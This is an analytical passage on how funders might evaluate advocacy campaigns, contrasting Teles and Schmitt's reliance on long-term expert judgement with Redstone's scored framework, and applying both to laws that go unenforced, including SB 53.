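Teles and Schmitt would drop most of this method. In their 2011 article they compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gases. Both lasted many years, spent heavily and won over important business interests. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They write that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, funders who graded the two campaigns by their results would learn the wrong lessons.

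Teles and Schmitt recommend evaluating organisations over the longest feasible period. They say a funder should spread its money over many groups and judge them together, accepting many failures for a few large successes. For each group, it should ask how well the staff adapt to surprises and whether people in the field listen to them. They compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who draws on long experience to interpret unreliable sources. They acknowledge that rivals will be too harsh about each other and friends too kind, and that all advocates have an incentive to overstate their own importance.

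Barkhorn and his colleagues replied that unaided judgement is biased, and that a fixed list of questions makes evaluators look beyond what is recent or familiar. The Western Energy Project, for example, regularly scored itself on Redstone's conditions and realised that it had been courting officials who could not make the decision it wanted. Written scores also let a funder compare its estimates with what happened later.

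The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Redstone offers its framework as a supplement to expert opinion. Teles and Schmitt insist that politics continues after a bill passes, and they want funders to ask whether advocates have a plausible plan to protect what they have won.

For unenforced laws, Teles and Schmitt are right about the time horizon and about the difficulty of giving one campaign credit for a vote, but less convincing about relying on trained judgement. Before a law passes, the important facts are often in private conversations, which an insider may understand best. Afterwards, many of the important facts are in budgets, staff lists and published documents, which an outsider can check. Insiders may even be worse at noticing that a law is not enforced, because advocates earn their reputations when it is signed and their friends probably celebrated the signing with them.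 A sensible funder would judge the advocates over ten years but check each year whether the law is being enforced, to avoid spending a decade paying for a rule that nobody applies.

A grader can address most of the other objections by marking stages out of order, lowering a score when legislators postpone a duty, and keeping a separate record of bills that a campaign blocked. Edelman's objection still stands. The value of an unenforced law depends partly on whether it makes a stronger law more or less likely, and no stage can record this because the stronger law does not yet exist. For SB 53 the entry should be "cannot tell". That could change in 2027, when a new governor and legislature take up the November recommendations and either build on the existing act or decide that it is enough.
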